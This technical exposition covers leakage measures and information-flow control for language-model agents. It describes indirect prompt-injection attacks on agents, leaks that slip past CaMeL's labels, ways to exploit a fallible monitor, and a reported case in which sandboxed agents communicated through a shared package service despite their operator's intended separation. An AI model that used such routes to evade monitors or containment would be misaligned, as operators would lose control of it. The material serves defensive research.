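This measures how much the observer's uncertainty falls on average. For a deterministic program, it equals H(Y), the entropy of the output.

An average can hide a serious risk. Lecture slides in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) show this by comparing two programs that each handle a random 64-bit secret. The first program publishes the whole secret if the secret's last three bits are all 0, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the secret's last nine bits.

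| Program | Shannon leakage | Chance of guessing the secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole secret, one time in eight | 8.17 bits | About 1 in 8 |
| Last nine bits, always | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The second program is slightly worse by Shannon's measure, but the first is far more dangerous if one correct guess is enough to do harm.

Min-entropy leakage measures that danger directly. Let V(X) be the probability that an observer's best single guess at the secret X is correct, and let V(X | Y) be the average of that probability after the observer sees the output Y.

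```
Min-entropy leakage  =  log2( V(X | Y) / V(X) )
```

Leakage here measures how much the output improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. One bit of leakage doubles the chance, and two bits quadruple it. The first program in the table leaks about 61 bits by this measure, and the second leaks 9.

For a deterministic program and a uniform secret, meaning one whose n values are all equally likely, the calculation is simple. Suppose the program has m distinct outputs:

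1. Before seeing the output, the observer guesses correctly with probability 1/n, so V(X) = 1/n.
2. After seeing an output, the observer's best strategy is to guess any one of the secrets that produce it, since they are all equally likely.
3. The observer therefore has one chosen guess for each output, m in all, and is right whenever the secret is one of them. Each has probability 1/n, so V(X | Y) = m/n.
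4. The ratio of m/n to 1/n is m, so the leakage is log2(m).

Only the number of distinct outputs matters, not how often each one occurs.

### Guessing a PIN

Suppose a program tells an attacker whether a guess at a random four-digit PIN is right or wrong. It has two outputs, so its min-entropy leakage is log2(2) = 1 bit. Its Shannon leakage is the entropy of an answer that is "right" once in 10,000 times:

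```
0.0001 · log2(10,000)  +  0.9999 · log2(1 / 0.9999)  ≈  0.0015 bits
```

The Shannon leakage is so small because the answer is nearly always "wrong", which eliminates only one of the 10,000 PINs and hardly reduces the attacker's uncertainty. But the attacker's chance of naming the PIN in one try doubles, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Half of the new chance comes from the tested PIN being right, and half from guessing correctly among the other 9,999 after a "wrong".

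A leakage of 1 bit means that an attacker's chance of guessing the PIN has doubled, but if that chance was tiny, it is still tiny, and the PIN may not be in danger. To judge the risk, a bank would also need to know the attacker's chance of success after the leak.

Now let the attacker test k different PINs, where k is at most 9,999. Either one of the k guesses is right or none is, so there are k + 1 possible outcomes.

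```
Min-entropy leakage  =  log2(k + 1)

Shannon leakage      =  q · log2(10,000)  +  (1 − q) · log2(1 / (1 − q)),
                        where q = k / 10,000
```

| Guesses tested | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of naming the PIN afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 bits | 1 bit | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.0044 bits | 2 bits | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.15 bits | 6.66 bits | 1.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.47 bits | 9.97 bits | 10.01% |
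| 9,999 | 13.29 bits | 13.29 bits | 100% |

The last column includes one final guess after the tests, so an attacker who tests a tenth of all PINs has a 10.01% chance of finding the right one. Measured by min-entropy, the first test leaks 1 bit, the second adds another 0.58 and the third another 0.42. After 14 tests the attacker's chance is only 0.15%, although counting 1 bit for every test would imply that the whole PIN had leaked.

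### Channel capacity

Both calculations assume that every PIN is equally likely. Channel capacity doesn't require knowing the probabilities, because it is the highest Shannon leakage that any distribution of the secret can produce. For a deterministic program with m possible outputs, the capacity is log2(m), because some distribution of the secret makes all the outputs equally likely. This equals the min-entropy leakage for a uniform secret.

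The capacity of the PIN check is therefore 1 bit, which it reaches only if the tested PIN is correct half the time. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) makes the same point with a random 64-bit password. Testing one password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits by Shannon's measure, but the capacity is again 1 bit.

Shannon leakage becomes the larger of the two measures if the tested PIN is right half of the time and the other 9,999 share the remaining probability equally. The Shannon leakage is then 1 bit. The min-entropy leakage is only about 0.0001 bits, because the attacker would have guessed that PIN anyway and had a 50% chance of being right.

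Timing channels are usually noisy, and the highest possible min-entropy leakage of a noisy channel can exceed its capacity. Suppose S tries to send N one random bit through a delay, and N reads it correctly three times out of four. N's chance of guessing the bit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the min-entropy leakage is log2(1.5), or about 0.58 bits. The capacity is only about 0.19 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) explains that capacity counts only what the receiver can reconstruct reliably, and therefore recommends capacity for covert channels, where two parties cooperate to send a message.

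Buckley and colleagues used channel capacity to test part of seL4's time protection. When two domains shared one copy of the kernel, they measured a timing channel with a capacity of 0.0096 bits per observation. With separate copies, the capacity fell to 0.0001 bits, no more than they would expect from sampling error.

Even the larger figure is small, but the leak can be harmful if the sender can use the channel often. At 0.0096 bits per observation, two cooperating domains would need at least about 27,000 observations to transmit a 256-bit key reliably. At a hypothetical rate of 100 observations per second, that would take less than five minutes.

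## Information-flow policies for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model for its next action and carries it out, using tools that read files, search the web or send messages. If the sandbox S runs such an agent, the agent reads I's records as before but also reads web pages, so the policy needs a new arrow, W ⇝ S. A kernel or hypervisor can still keep K and N separate from S, but it treats everything inside S as one domain, so it cannot determine whether a message for D came from the records, a web page or the user's own request.

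The difference matters because anyone can write a web page. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some project emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker. To stop such attacks, several research groups attach secrecy and integrity labels to the data inside the agent.

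### How labels accumulate

In ordinary code, a compiler can list the variables that each assignment uses, but a language model's output may depend on any word in its context, which is all the text it reads before it answers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, names this mixing of inputs as the main difficulty in applying information-flow control to agents. It is safest to assume that the model may be any function of its context, so its output must carry the most restrictive label of everything it has read.

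| Text in the context | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's task | Public | Trusted |
| A web page | Public | Untrusted |
| A confidential file | Secret | Trusted |
| Whatever the model writes next | Secret | Untrusted |

Costa and colleagues describe two typical rules for tool calls. The agent may send information only to people allowed to read all of its sources, and an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, may depend only on trusted data. The output in the last row fails both rules, so the agent cannot use it to search the web, since the query might contain the secret, or to pay an invoice, since the web page might have chosen the amount. The agent can still show its answer to a user who is allowed to read the file. Nearly every other useful action needs declassification, endorsement or both, and nonmalleable information flow rules out both for data that an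 attacker has influenced but is not allowed to read.

More detailed labels delay the problem. A label can list the people who may read a document, and only people on both lists may then read text based on two documents. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read a summary of both. Each additional document can shorten the list but never lengthen it.

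Costa and colleagues measured how enforcing the information-flow rules affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They tested a simple agent that puts every tool result into its context. With no attacker present, enforcing the rules reduced the share of tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack.

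### CaMeL: planning from trusted input

One way to keep the planner's context trusted is to use two models. Simon Willison proposed this "dual-LLM pattern" in 2023, and CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program to carry it out.
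2. An interpreter runs the program. If the program has to understand untrusted text, for example to find a date in an email, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy written for that tool.

An instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the email. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, such as the attacker's bank account number, so the fourth step is still necessary.

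CaMeL has no theorem that its tracking is sound. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found leaks in it. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. The following program, based on a classic example by Fenton, avoids the mark:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp  = False
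if tmp:                  rich = False
if rich:                 send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

| | High balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| First "if" | Sets tmp to False and marks it secret | Does nothing, so tmp stays True and public |
| Second "if" | Does nothing, so rich stays True and public | Sets rich to False, still public |
| Third "if" | Sends the email | Does nothing |

The email reveals whether the balance is high, but the variable that controls the email is marked public in both runs. The monitor misses the leak because it cannot mark an assignment that never happens.

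A second leak occurs outside the interpreter. If a policy blocks the program, ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can leak the whole secret, just as repeatedly restarting a stuck program can.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two different models. Without policy checks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other. With checks, it completed 18 with each model. Among the attacked runs that finished, attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 without checks and none of 588 with them. Most of the protection against these attacks came from planning before reading, and the policies stopped the few that still succeeded.

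### FIDES: hiding values from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next action after each tool call, instead of writing the whole program first. It protects the planner as follows:

1. The context begins with the user's request and the label "trusted and public".
2. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with that of the context. The planner may read a field whose label is no more restrictive. FIDES stores any other field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
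3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool. FIDES fills in the value, together with its label, and checks the call against the policy.
4. If the planner needs to know more, it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable and store the answer in a new variable. It can also open a variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label.

The planner can have three emails summarised and send the summary to a colleague without opening a variable. The quarantined model writes the summary into a variable, and the planner passes that variable to the messaging tool. A malicious email could still make the summary false or empty, but it could not change the recipient.

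Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted data, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that limit in the label. A policy can then endorse the answer, accepting it as a basis for trusted actions, because an attacker can influence it by at most one bit.

For the security tests, Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every attack in the same setting. Against the simple agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES allowed 21 without checks, since the planner could still open a variable and obey what it found there. With checks, neither agent allowed any. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed with the model GPT-4o when there was no attack:

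| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding values recovered part of the loss in every task category except travel, where the rules rarely blocked the simple agent and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

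The experiment did not use the yes-or-no answers. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator would not know the attacks in advance. The result of zero successful attacks is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether an operator would label the right fields.

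### SPA: labels that last between requests

An attack can also persist in an agent's memory. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and receives the request "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday" on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can pay the attacker even when its plan on Tuesday is entirely correct.

The SPA system calls its planner once per request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language whose syntax makes every dependency explicit, including those that arise from branches. SPA checks the labels for the whole plan before any tool runs. If the check fails, the request fails and the planner cannot retry, since a retry could exploit the checker's feedback. SPA stores results with their labels. Later planners read only a description of each result, and SPA restores the value with its original label when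 the plan runs.

On AgentDojo, the label checks reduced successful attacks to zero but reduced completed tasks from 53% to 29%. On a version of the benchmark with linked requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to plans that use untrusted tool results in trusted actions, which many legitimate tasks require.

### Explicit secrecy and what it leaves out

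Costa and colleagues show that label tracking of the kind FIDES uses can enforce "explicit secrecy", a weaker property than noninterference. Fix one path that the agent might take, meaning one sequence of tool calls, and let g(s) be the stored data that results from following this path from state s. Explicit secrecy requires the following for every possible path:

```
If s and t agree on all public data,
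then g(s) and g(t) agree on all public data.
```

An agent that copies a secret file into a public message violates this condition, because the message changes with the file. But the definition does not compare different paths. Suppose the planner has opened a patient's secret diagnosis, and variables x and y hold two public leaflets. The planner posts x on a public website if the diagnosis is positive and y if it is negative. Each post contains only public text, so each path satisfies the condition, but anyone who knows how the planner chooses between the leaflets can infer the diagnosis from the one it posts.

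Costa and colleagues knowingly accept this leak because they think full noninterference would in effect ban any tool call with public effects after a call that may have read a secret. They assume in their proof that the model is deterministic.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for a whole programming language, the LLMbda calculus, rather than for a single agent. Programs in this language can send a prompt to a model, copy a conversation for temporary use, or clear it. A programmer can therefore write the dual-model pattern by asking the quarantined question in a cleared copy of the conversation.

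Every value and every conversation has a label. If a model answers with code, that code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. A planner that has read the secret diagnosis therefore cannot leak it through its choice of leaflet, because the choice carries the conversation's label. The language also stops a program before it writes to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. This closes the gap in CaMeL's tracking of skipped assignments.

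Because language models sample their outputs randomly, the theorem compares probabilities. For two inputs that look the same to an observer, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the observer sees result x from the first and second input, respectively.

```
There are numbers r(x), with a sum of at most 1, such that
p(x) ≤ r(x) and q(x) ≤ r(x) for every result x.
```

The values of p may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run never finishes or that a check stops it. If both inputs always lead to a result, the condition requires p and q to be equal. The next table shows what else the condition allows.

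| Secret | "Yes" | "No" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1, in a program that satisfies the condition | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, in a program that violates it | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

For the first program, r can be 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". For the second, r would have to be at least 0.7 for "yes" and at least 0.4 for "no", which add up to more than 1. Like most definitions for programs, this one lets a secret affect whether a run finishes.

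The theorem holds for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, regardless of the model's probabilities. A second theorem shows that the guarantee for secrets still holds however often a program endorses untrusted data and whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies. Integrity has no such guarantee, because the purpose of endorsement is to remove the "untrusted" label. Garby and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check the proofs and verify the interpreter that runs the agents. The main gap is that their formal model treats tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas real ones are outside it.

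Randori, a language-model agent, was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its model first refines its code on simulated tools until the code works, then runs it once on the real data. If the model learned from errors on the real data, its next plan would carry that data's labels. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's code had endorsed the file, so the checks let the payment through.

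About two thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning in advance was enough to defeat them. The other third, which included both successful attacks, are a better test of the labels.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

A theorem about labels still depends on somebody deciding what an agent may release, and that decision changes with each task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids writing a release policy by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference has the same fixed plan and the same monitor, which allows or denies each tool call, but its model never obeys untrusted text. In simplified form, the definition is:

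```
If an attacker can tell two secrets apart by watching the real agent,
then some input also lets the attacker tell them apart
by watching the reference agent.
```

If an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, the injection "send your calendar" does no extra harm by this definition, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. An injection that obtains a password reset code violates the definition, because no email makes the reference agent send one. The task determines what may be released, as the list of permitted expressions does in delimited release.

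Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that when the model obeys an injection does not depend on secrets. It does not show that the agent is useful, since a monitor that denies every call is also secure. The proofs are written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and also cover 25 small example agents. The theory does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

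### Exact approvals

An agent that must send something after reading untrusted text needs a way to release data. Exact approvals and APPA's recovery system use fixed rules to enforce each release, so a proof can cover the enforcement. Systems that ask a model to judge the data, or that estimate its influence, depend on a measured error rate at this step.

Dongol shows why the wording of an approval matters. Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, and the email contains an injection that tells the agent to send out her private data.

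| What Alice approves | What the injection can do |
|---|---|
| The next use of the email tool | Send the private data, which also uses up the approval |
| The exact message | Send only the message that she approved |

Dongol proves that the second kind is secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages. An attacker who can also time the messages may learn whether the private data equals the approved reply, because if it does, the injected call succeeds and the reply arrives one step early.

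*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime system for agents that keep their memory and create new tools. For highly sensitive data, the system uses exact approvals, each of which applies to one sender, one recipient, one message and particular versions of the source data. Sending the message uses up the approval and leaves the labels of the source data unchanged. The approval doesn't make untrusted data trusted, so it declassifies without endorsing. Messages between an agent's own processes keep their labels, so the agent can't remove a label by passing data through a helper.

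Zhang states rules that the system should enforce and reports tests of them, but does not claim a noninterference theorem. In the main evaluation, the system completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals. Zhang says the system does not eliminate prompt injection or provide a verified sandbox.

### APPA: recovery instead of refusal

People who must approve many messages grow tired of checking them. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, therefore try to find another way forward when a check fails. They prove that an agent whose context is too secret for a recipient, or too untrusted for an action, cannot solve the problem by reading more, because labels only become more restrictive. APPA instead searches a list of remedies that the operator has registered:

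- completing an earlier step that the policy requires
- obtaining approval for the exact call from a person, a fixed rule or another model
- passing the data through a trusted program that, for example, removes names
- reading the data in a temporary copy of the agent

The temporary copy, or "child branch", keeps the main context usable. It starts with the same context, reads the restricted data and returns one value from a fixed set. APPA then discards the copy, and the main context's label doesn't change. The returned value has its own label, so sending it elsewhere may still need approval. A malicious document can make the copy return a false value from the set.

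APPA checks the label that a call would produce before making the call. If it checked the context's current label instead, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one operation could pass, because the context would still be public when the call began.

Under the main security theorem, a call that breaks a rule on releasing information can go ahead only if an authority authorized by the operator approves that exact call. Approvals cannot carry over to later calls, and the model cannot forge one through the text it produces. Kravchenko and colleagues state that this is "not general noninterference". If the authority is another model, the theorem guarantees that this model approved the call, but not that its decision was correct.

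In 6,600 test episodes, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that tested its protection. If those episodes were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be about 0.2%. Real attackers can also study the system and adapt.

### A separate model as declassifier

A language model can often detect when a paraphrase reveals a secret, which rules about labels cannot do. But if the agent's own model is used for this check, an attacker can influence the result through the conversation.

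*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that instructs the agent to ask for consent before sharing personal information. In one attack, the attacker asks the agent to clean up a document that mixes real and invented records. The agent refuses to delete the real records, which reveals to the attacker which ones are real. It never treats the task as a request for information, so it never asks for consent. This attack and two similar ones leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items.

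The FlowSeal system puts a check outside the conversation. It labels personal records by where they came from and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data. When a release needs judgement, a separate model that does not read the attacker's conversation compares the protected records with the proposed output. The agent cannot skip this comparison.

Shim and colleagues prove a "no-write-down" property, like the rule in the Bell–La Padula model that stops secrets from reaching public files. The proof cannot guarantee that the separate model's decisions are correct. In their tests, at most 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. They did not try to defend against prompt injection.

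Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. An attacker who can search for the monitor's mistakes may need far fewer attempts.

### GIF: estimating influence

A context label treats every word as if it fully determined the output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each passage influenced the output. In one example, an agent screening job applicants reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

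A model represents each word as a list of numbers. GIF considers small random changes U, with variance τ, to the numbers for one passage, and asks how much the model's next word Y would reveal about them. This is the mutual information I(U; Y), the same quantity as Shannon leakage with U as the secret. Computing it exactly is impractical, so GIF uses a simpler channel:

```
GIF(τ)   =  ½ · log det(I + τM)
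I(U; Y)  ≤  GIF(τ) + an error that shrinks faster than τ
```

In the first line, I is the identity matrix, and M measures how strongly the probabilities of the next word respond to a change in each direction. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The proof assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the given text.

The theorem concerns tiny changes to the numbers, but an attacker wants to tell whole secrets apart, such as a positive and a negative diagnosis. A model could respond weakly to tiny changes but strongly to a different word, so a low score does not prove that a secret is safe. Calculating the score exactly would take a lot of computation, so the working system estimates it from random samples.

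GIF passes the most influential passages to a smaller model, which makes the final decision to release or block. With this help, an 8-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5's accuracy at less than one eightieth of the cost. The proof covers only the local estimate of influence, so the evidence that the final decisions are correct is the measured accuracy.

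## What a containment proof says when the permitted channels carry a lot

The policy in the running example has no arrow from S to W. If D passes W a copy of whatever S writes, the confidential records can reach the outside world in full, but the system still satisfies the intransitive policy.

### A downgrader that copies everything

Take the machine with the buffer and the mailbox, add an inbox for the records, and let each of the three hold a file of any size. The machine has four actions:

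| Action | Domain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| deliver(x) | I | Puts the records x in the inbox |
| compute | S | Copies the inbox into the buffer |
| release | D | Copies the buffer into the mailbox |
| read | W | Returns the contents of the mailbox |

K and N have their own memory. Their actions use nothing else, and no other domain's actions touch it.

After the trace deliver(x) · compute · release, W's "read" returns the complete records. The set of sources for W, computed backwards from the end of the trace, grows from {W} to {D, W}, {S, D, W} and then {I, S, D, W}. The intransitive purge therefore keeps all three actions. Both sides of the security equation describe the same run, so they are equal.

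In the longer trace deliver(x) · compute · release · deliver(y) · compute, D does not act after deliver(y), so the purge for W removes deliver(y) and the compute that follows it. W reads x with or without those two actions.

The unwinding conditions cover every other trace. Let S's view be the inbox, D's view the buffer and W's view the mailbox. I's view includes none of these, K's view is only K's memory, and N's view is only N's memory.

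- Output consistency holds because "read" returns only the mailbox, which is W's view. The actions of I, S and D return nothing, and those of K and N depend only on their own memory.
- Local respect holds because "deliver" changes only what S sees, "compute" changes only what D sees, and "release" changes only what W sees. The policy has an arrow for each of these.
- Weak step consistency holds because each new value depends only on the action itself or on what the acting domain sees. "Deliver" puts the same x in the inbox whatever was there before, the new buffer depends only on the inbox, and the new mailbox depends only on the buffer.

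Rushby's theorem implies that the machine is secure under the intransitive purge definition, and van der Meyden's result implies that it is also TA-secure. The machine even satisfies the stricter TO-security, because D can see the whole buffer before releasing it.

The proof does not depend on "release" making an exact copy. The same argument works if D writes f(buffer) to the mailbox, for any function f, because f(buffer) still depends only on D's view. The function could return a total, a single word or the entire file. The theorem holds in each case, so an operator cannot use it to choose among these functions.

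Rushby makes this point in a footnote about the encryption controller, where he writes that it is "a separate problem to specify what those components must do". The adder in his three-register example is already a downgrader that passes on data without breaking the policy.

The theorem limits what a permissive D can release. S has no access to K's key or N's memory, so D cannot copy them from S's output. Nothing from S reaches W until D releases it. If the operator later replaces D with something stricter, the rest of the proof still holds.

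### How much an output can carry

When D copies everything, only the size of the output limits what W can learn about the records. Let m be the number of different outputs that W could receive. For a deterministic program and a uniform secret, the highest possible min-entropy leakage is log2(m) bits. Language models choose their words partly at random, and real secrets are rarely uniform, but log2(m) is still an upper bound. If p(y | x) is the probability of output y when the secret is x, then:

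```
V(X | Y)  =  the sum over all y of   max over x of  p(x) · p(y | x)
          ≤  the sum over all y of   max over x of  p(x)
          =  m · V(X)
```

The second line follows because p(y | x) is at most 1. Dividing by V(X) and taking the logarithm shows that the leakage is at most log2(m).

The table applies this to three kinds of output. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model writes by choosing one token after another.

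| Output | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000^1,000 | About 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes |
| A million yes-or-no answers | 2^1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits, or 125 kilobytes |

A million yes-or-no answers can therefore carry about 60 times as much as 1,000 tokens of free text, so limiting the size of each answer does little unless the number of answers is also limited. The calculation also has to count every outcome that W can distinguish. If D sometimes gives no answer, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes and can carry 1.58 bits. Allowing texts shorter than 1,000 tokens adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

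Whether 16,600 bits is a lot depends on the secret. If the records fill a gigabyte, S would need about 480,000 such texts to send them all. But one text can carry 64 encryption keys of 256 bits each, or a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 16,600 patients. Limiting output size is therefore a reasonable defence against copying a whole database, but a poor one if the attacker knows which small part is valuable.

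### Harm that needs few bits

These figures limit how much W can learn about the records, but not how much damage an output can do. Suppose S ignores the records and always writes the same malicious program. Only one output is possible, so the leakage is log2(1) = 0 bits and W learns nothing about the records, but the program can still harm anyone in W who runs it. Advice can also do harm without carrying information. If S always answers "yes" when asked whether a software update is safe to install, the answer tells the person nothing, but they may still install an unsafe update because of it.

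Agents have already done this kind of harm without leaving their sandboxes. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which an AI agent wrote a file inside its sandbox and a trusted program outside later ran it. A limit on writes doesn't prevent this, because the agent wrote only where it was allowed to, and the trusted program endorsed the file by running it.

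Willison (2026) describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT, which displays web pages written by the model inside a sandbox. Such a page could send a message to the surrounding page, which inserted part of the message as markup. With some further steps, an attacker could use this to obtain another user's private data. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

Keeping a key secret from S also does not stop S from using it. Willison describes a commercial sandbox in which the program receives only a placeholder for the key to an online service. When the program sends a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. S never has the real key, so it cannot leak it, but it can still make any request that the key authorises.

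The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, treats this as a separate problem from containment. It gives the example of an agent for gym reservations whose permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition. An arrow from D to W in the running example doesn't specify any of these.

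### When two sandboxes share a service

An operator may also permit a flow without noticing. Suppose two sandboxes, S1 and S2, can both read from and write to a service P, such as a store of software packages:

```
S1 ⇝ P      P ⇝ S1
S2 ⇝ P      P ⇝ S2
```

The policy has no arrow between S1 and S2, but it still lets information pass from S1 to S2 through P, which is a downgrader even if nobody thinks of it as one. If S1 uploads a file, P adds it to the catalogue and S2 reads the catalogue, the sources for S2 are S1, P and S2. The intransitive purge therefore keeps the upload, and the policy allows S2 to see it.

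If P is a shared folder that takes no actions of its own, drawing it as a separate domain hides a direct flow from S1 to S2. S1 can alter a location that S2 can observe, so Rushby's access rule requires the arrow S1 ⇝ S2.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate communicated through a package service they were allowed to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR counted roughly 1,200 of these agents.

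A kernel proof could not have ruled out that flow as long as the policy gave every agent write access to the same service. Two stricter policies would express the intended separation.

```
Read-only service:     P ⇝ S1              P ⇝ S2

Separate copies:       S1 ⇝ P1,  P1 ⇝ S1
                       S2 ⇝ P2,  P2 ⇝ S2
```

Under either policy, no chain of arrows leads from S1 to S2. The set of sources for S2 contains only domains with such a chain, so it never includes S1, and the purge deletes all of S1's actions. S2 must then see what it would have seen if S1 had never acted. Designers who want to separate two domains should therefore check the policy for any path from one to the other, not just a direct arrow.

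The read-only policy rules out even a download counter in P. With a counter, a request by S1 would change P's state, which violates local respect because S1 has no arrow to P. The policy also rules out fetching a package when someone first requests it and then listing it as available, because S1 could signal to S2 by choosing which packages to request. P's contents therefore cannot depend on requests, so the sandboxes can use only packages that the operator chose in advance.

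Separate copies let each sandbox store its own files, but they take up more space and someone has to keep them up to date. If both copies get their packages from a common source, that source must be read-only too. OpenAI's remedies are similar. According to its technical report, the company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services its sandboxes can still reach.

Software can check a policy for unintended paths. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes how to translate the policies of OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox for agents, into formulas for the solver Z3. According to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), Nvidia is adopting the policy language Cedar partly because a program can always decide how two Cedar policies compare. Such a check can reveal that a proposed change gives an agent new access, but not what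 the agent will send over a connection that both the old and new policies allow.

These repairs would not work for every shared service. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) starts from the OpenAI case. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly tries to assess other people's arguments about the question in the title. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that the agents in separate sandboxes could leave instructions for one another, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. If the shared service were email or a shared document, and the agents were personal assistants belonging to different people, the same two conditions could produce a worm, in which a message takes over one agent and that agent passes it on to the next.

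A read-only mailbox or a private copy of everyone's email would prevent this, but then nobody could send anything. Email exists to carry messages between people who do not fully trust each other, so the policy has to allow the path a worm would use. Protection then has to come from a downgrader that checks the messages, or from agents that don't follow instructions in them. Green's comparison seems right about where path-based policies stop being useful, though separating the sandboxes' package stores would still have been worthwhile.

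### Specifying what the downgrader does

To address the copying downgrader, someone should specify D and prove that it meets the specification. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) shows how to include the specification in the policy by attaching a "filter function" to an arrow, which defines what information may pass along it. An arrow without a filter places no limit on the information.

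In the running example, suppose the arrow from D to W allows only the total of the numbers in the buffer. In the notation of TA-security, with f(α) as that total after the trace α, the rule for a release could change as follows:

```
Without a filter:   ta(α · release, W)  =  (ta(α, W), ta(α, D), release)
With a filter:      ta(α · release, W)  =  (ta(α, W), f(α))
```

The traces deliver(2, 3) · compute · release and deliver(3, 2) · compute · release both have a total of 5, so W is allowed to learn the same thing from each and must see the same mailbox. The copying D puts "2, 3" in the mailbox after the first trace and "3, 2" after the second, so it violates the new policy. A D that publishes only the total satisfies it.

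This closes the gap in the original policy, but the filter describes only D, not S. A hostile S can still choose what to put in the buffer, so the system fails robust declassification. If D accepts only totals from 0 to 100, each choice can carry up to 6.66 bits.

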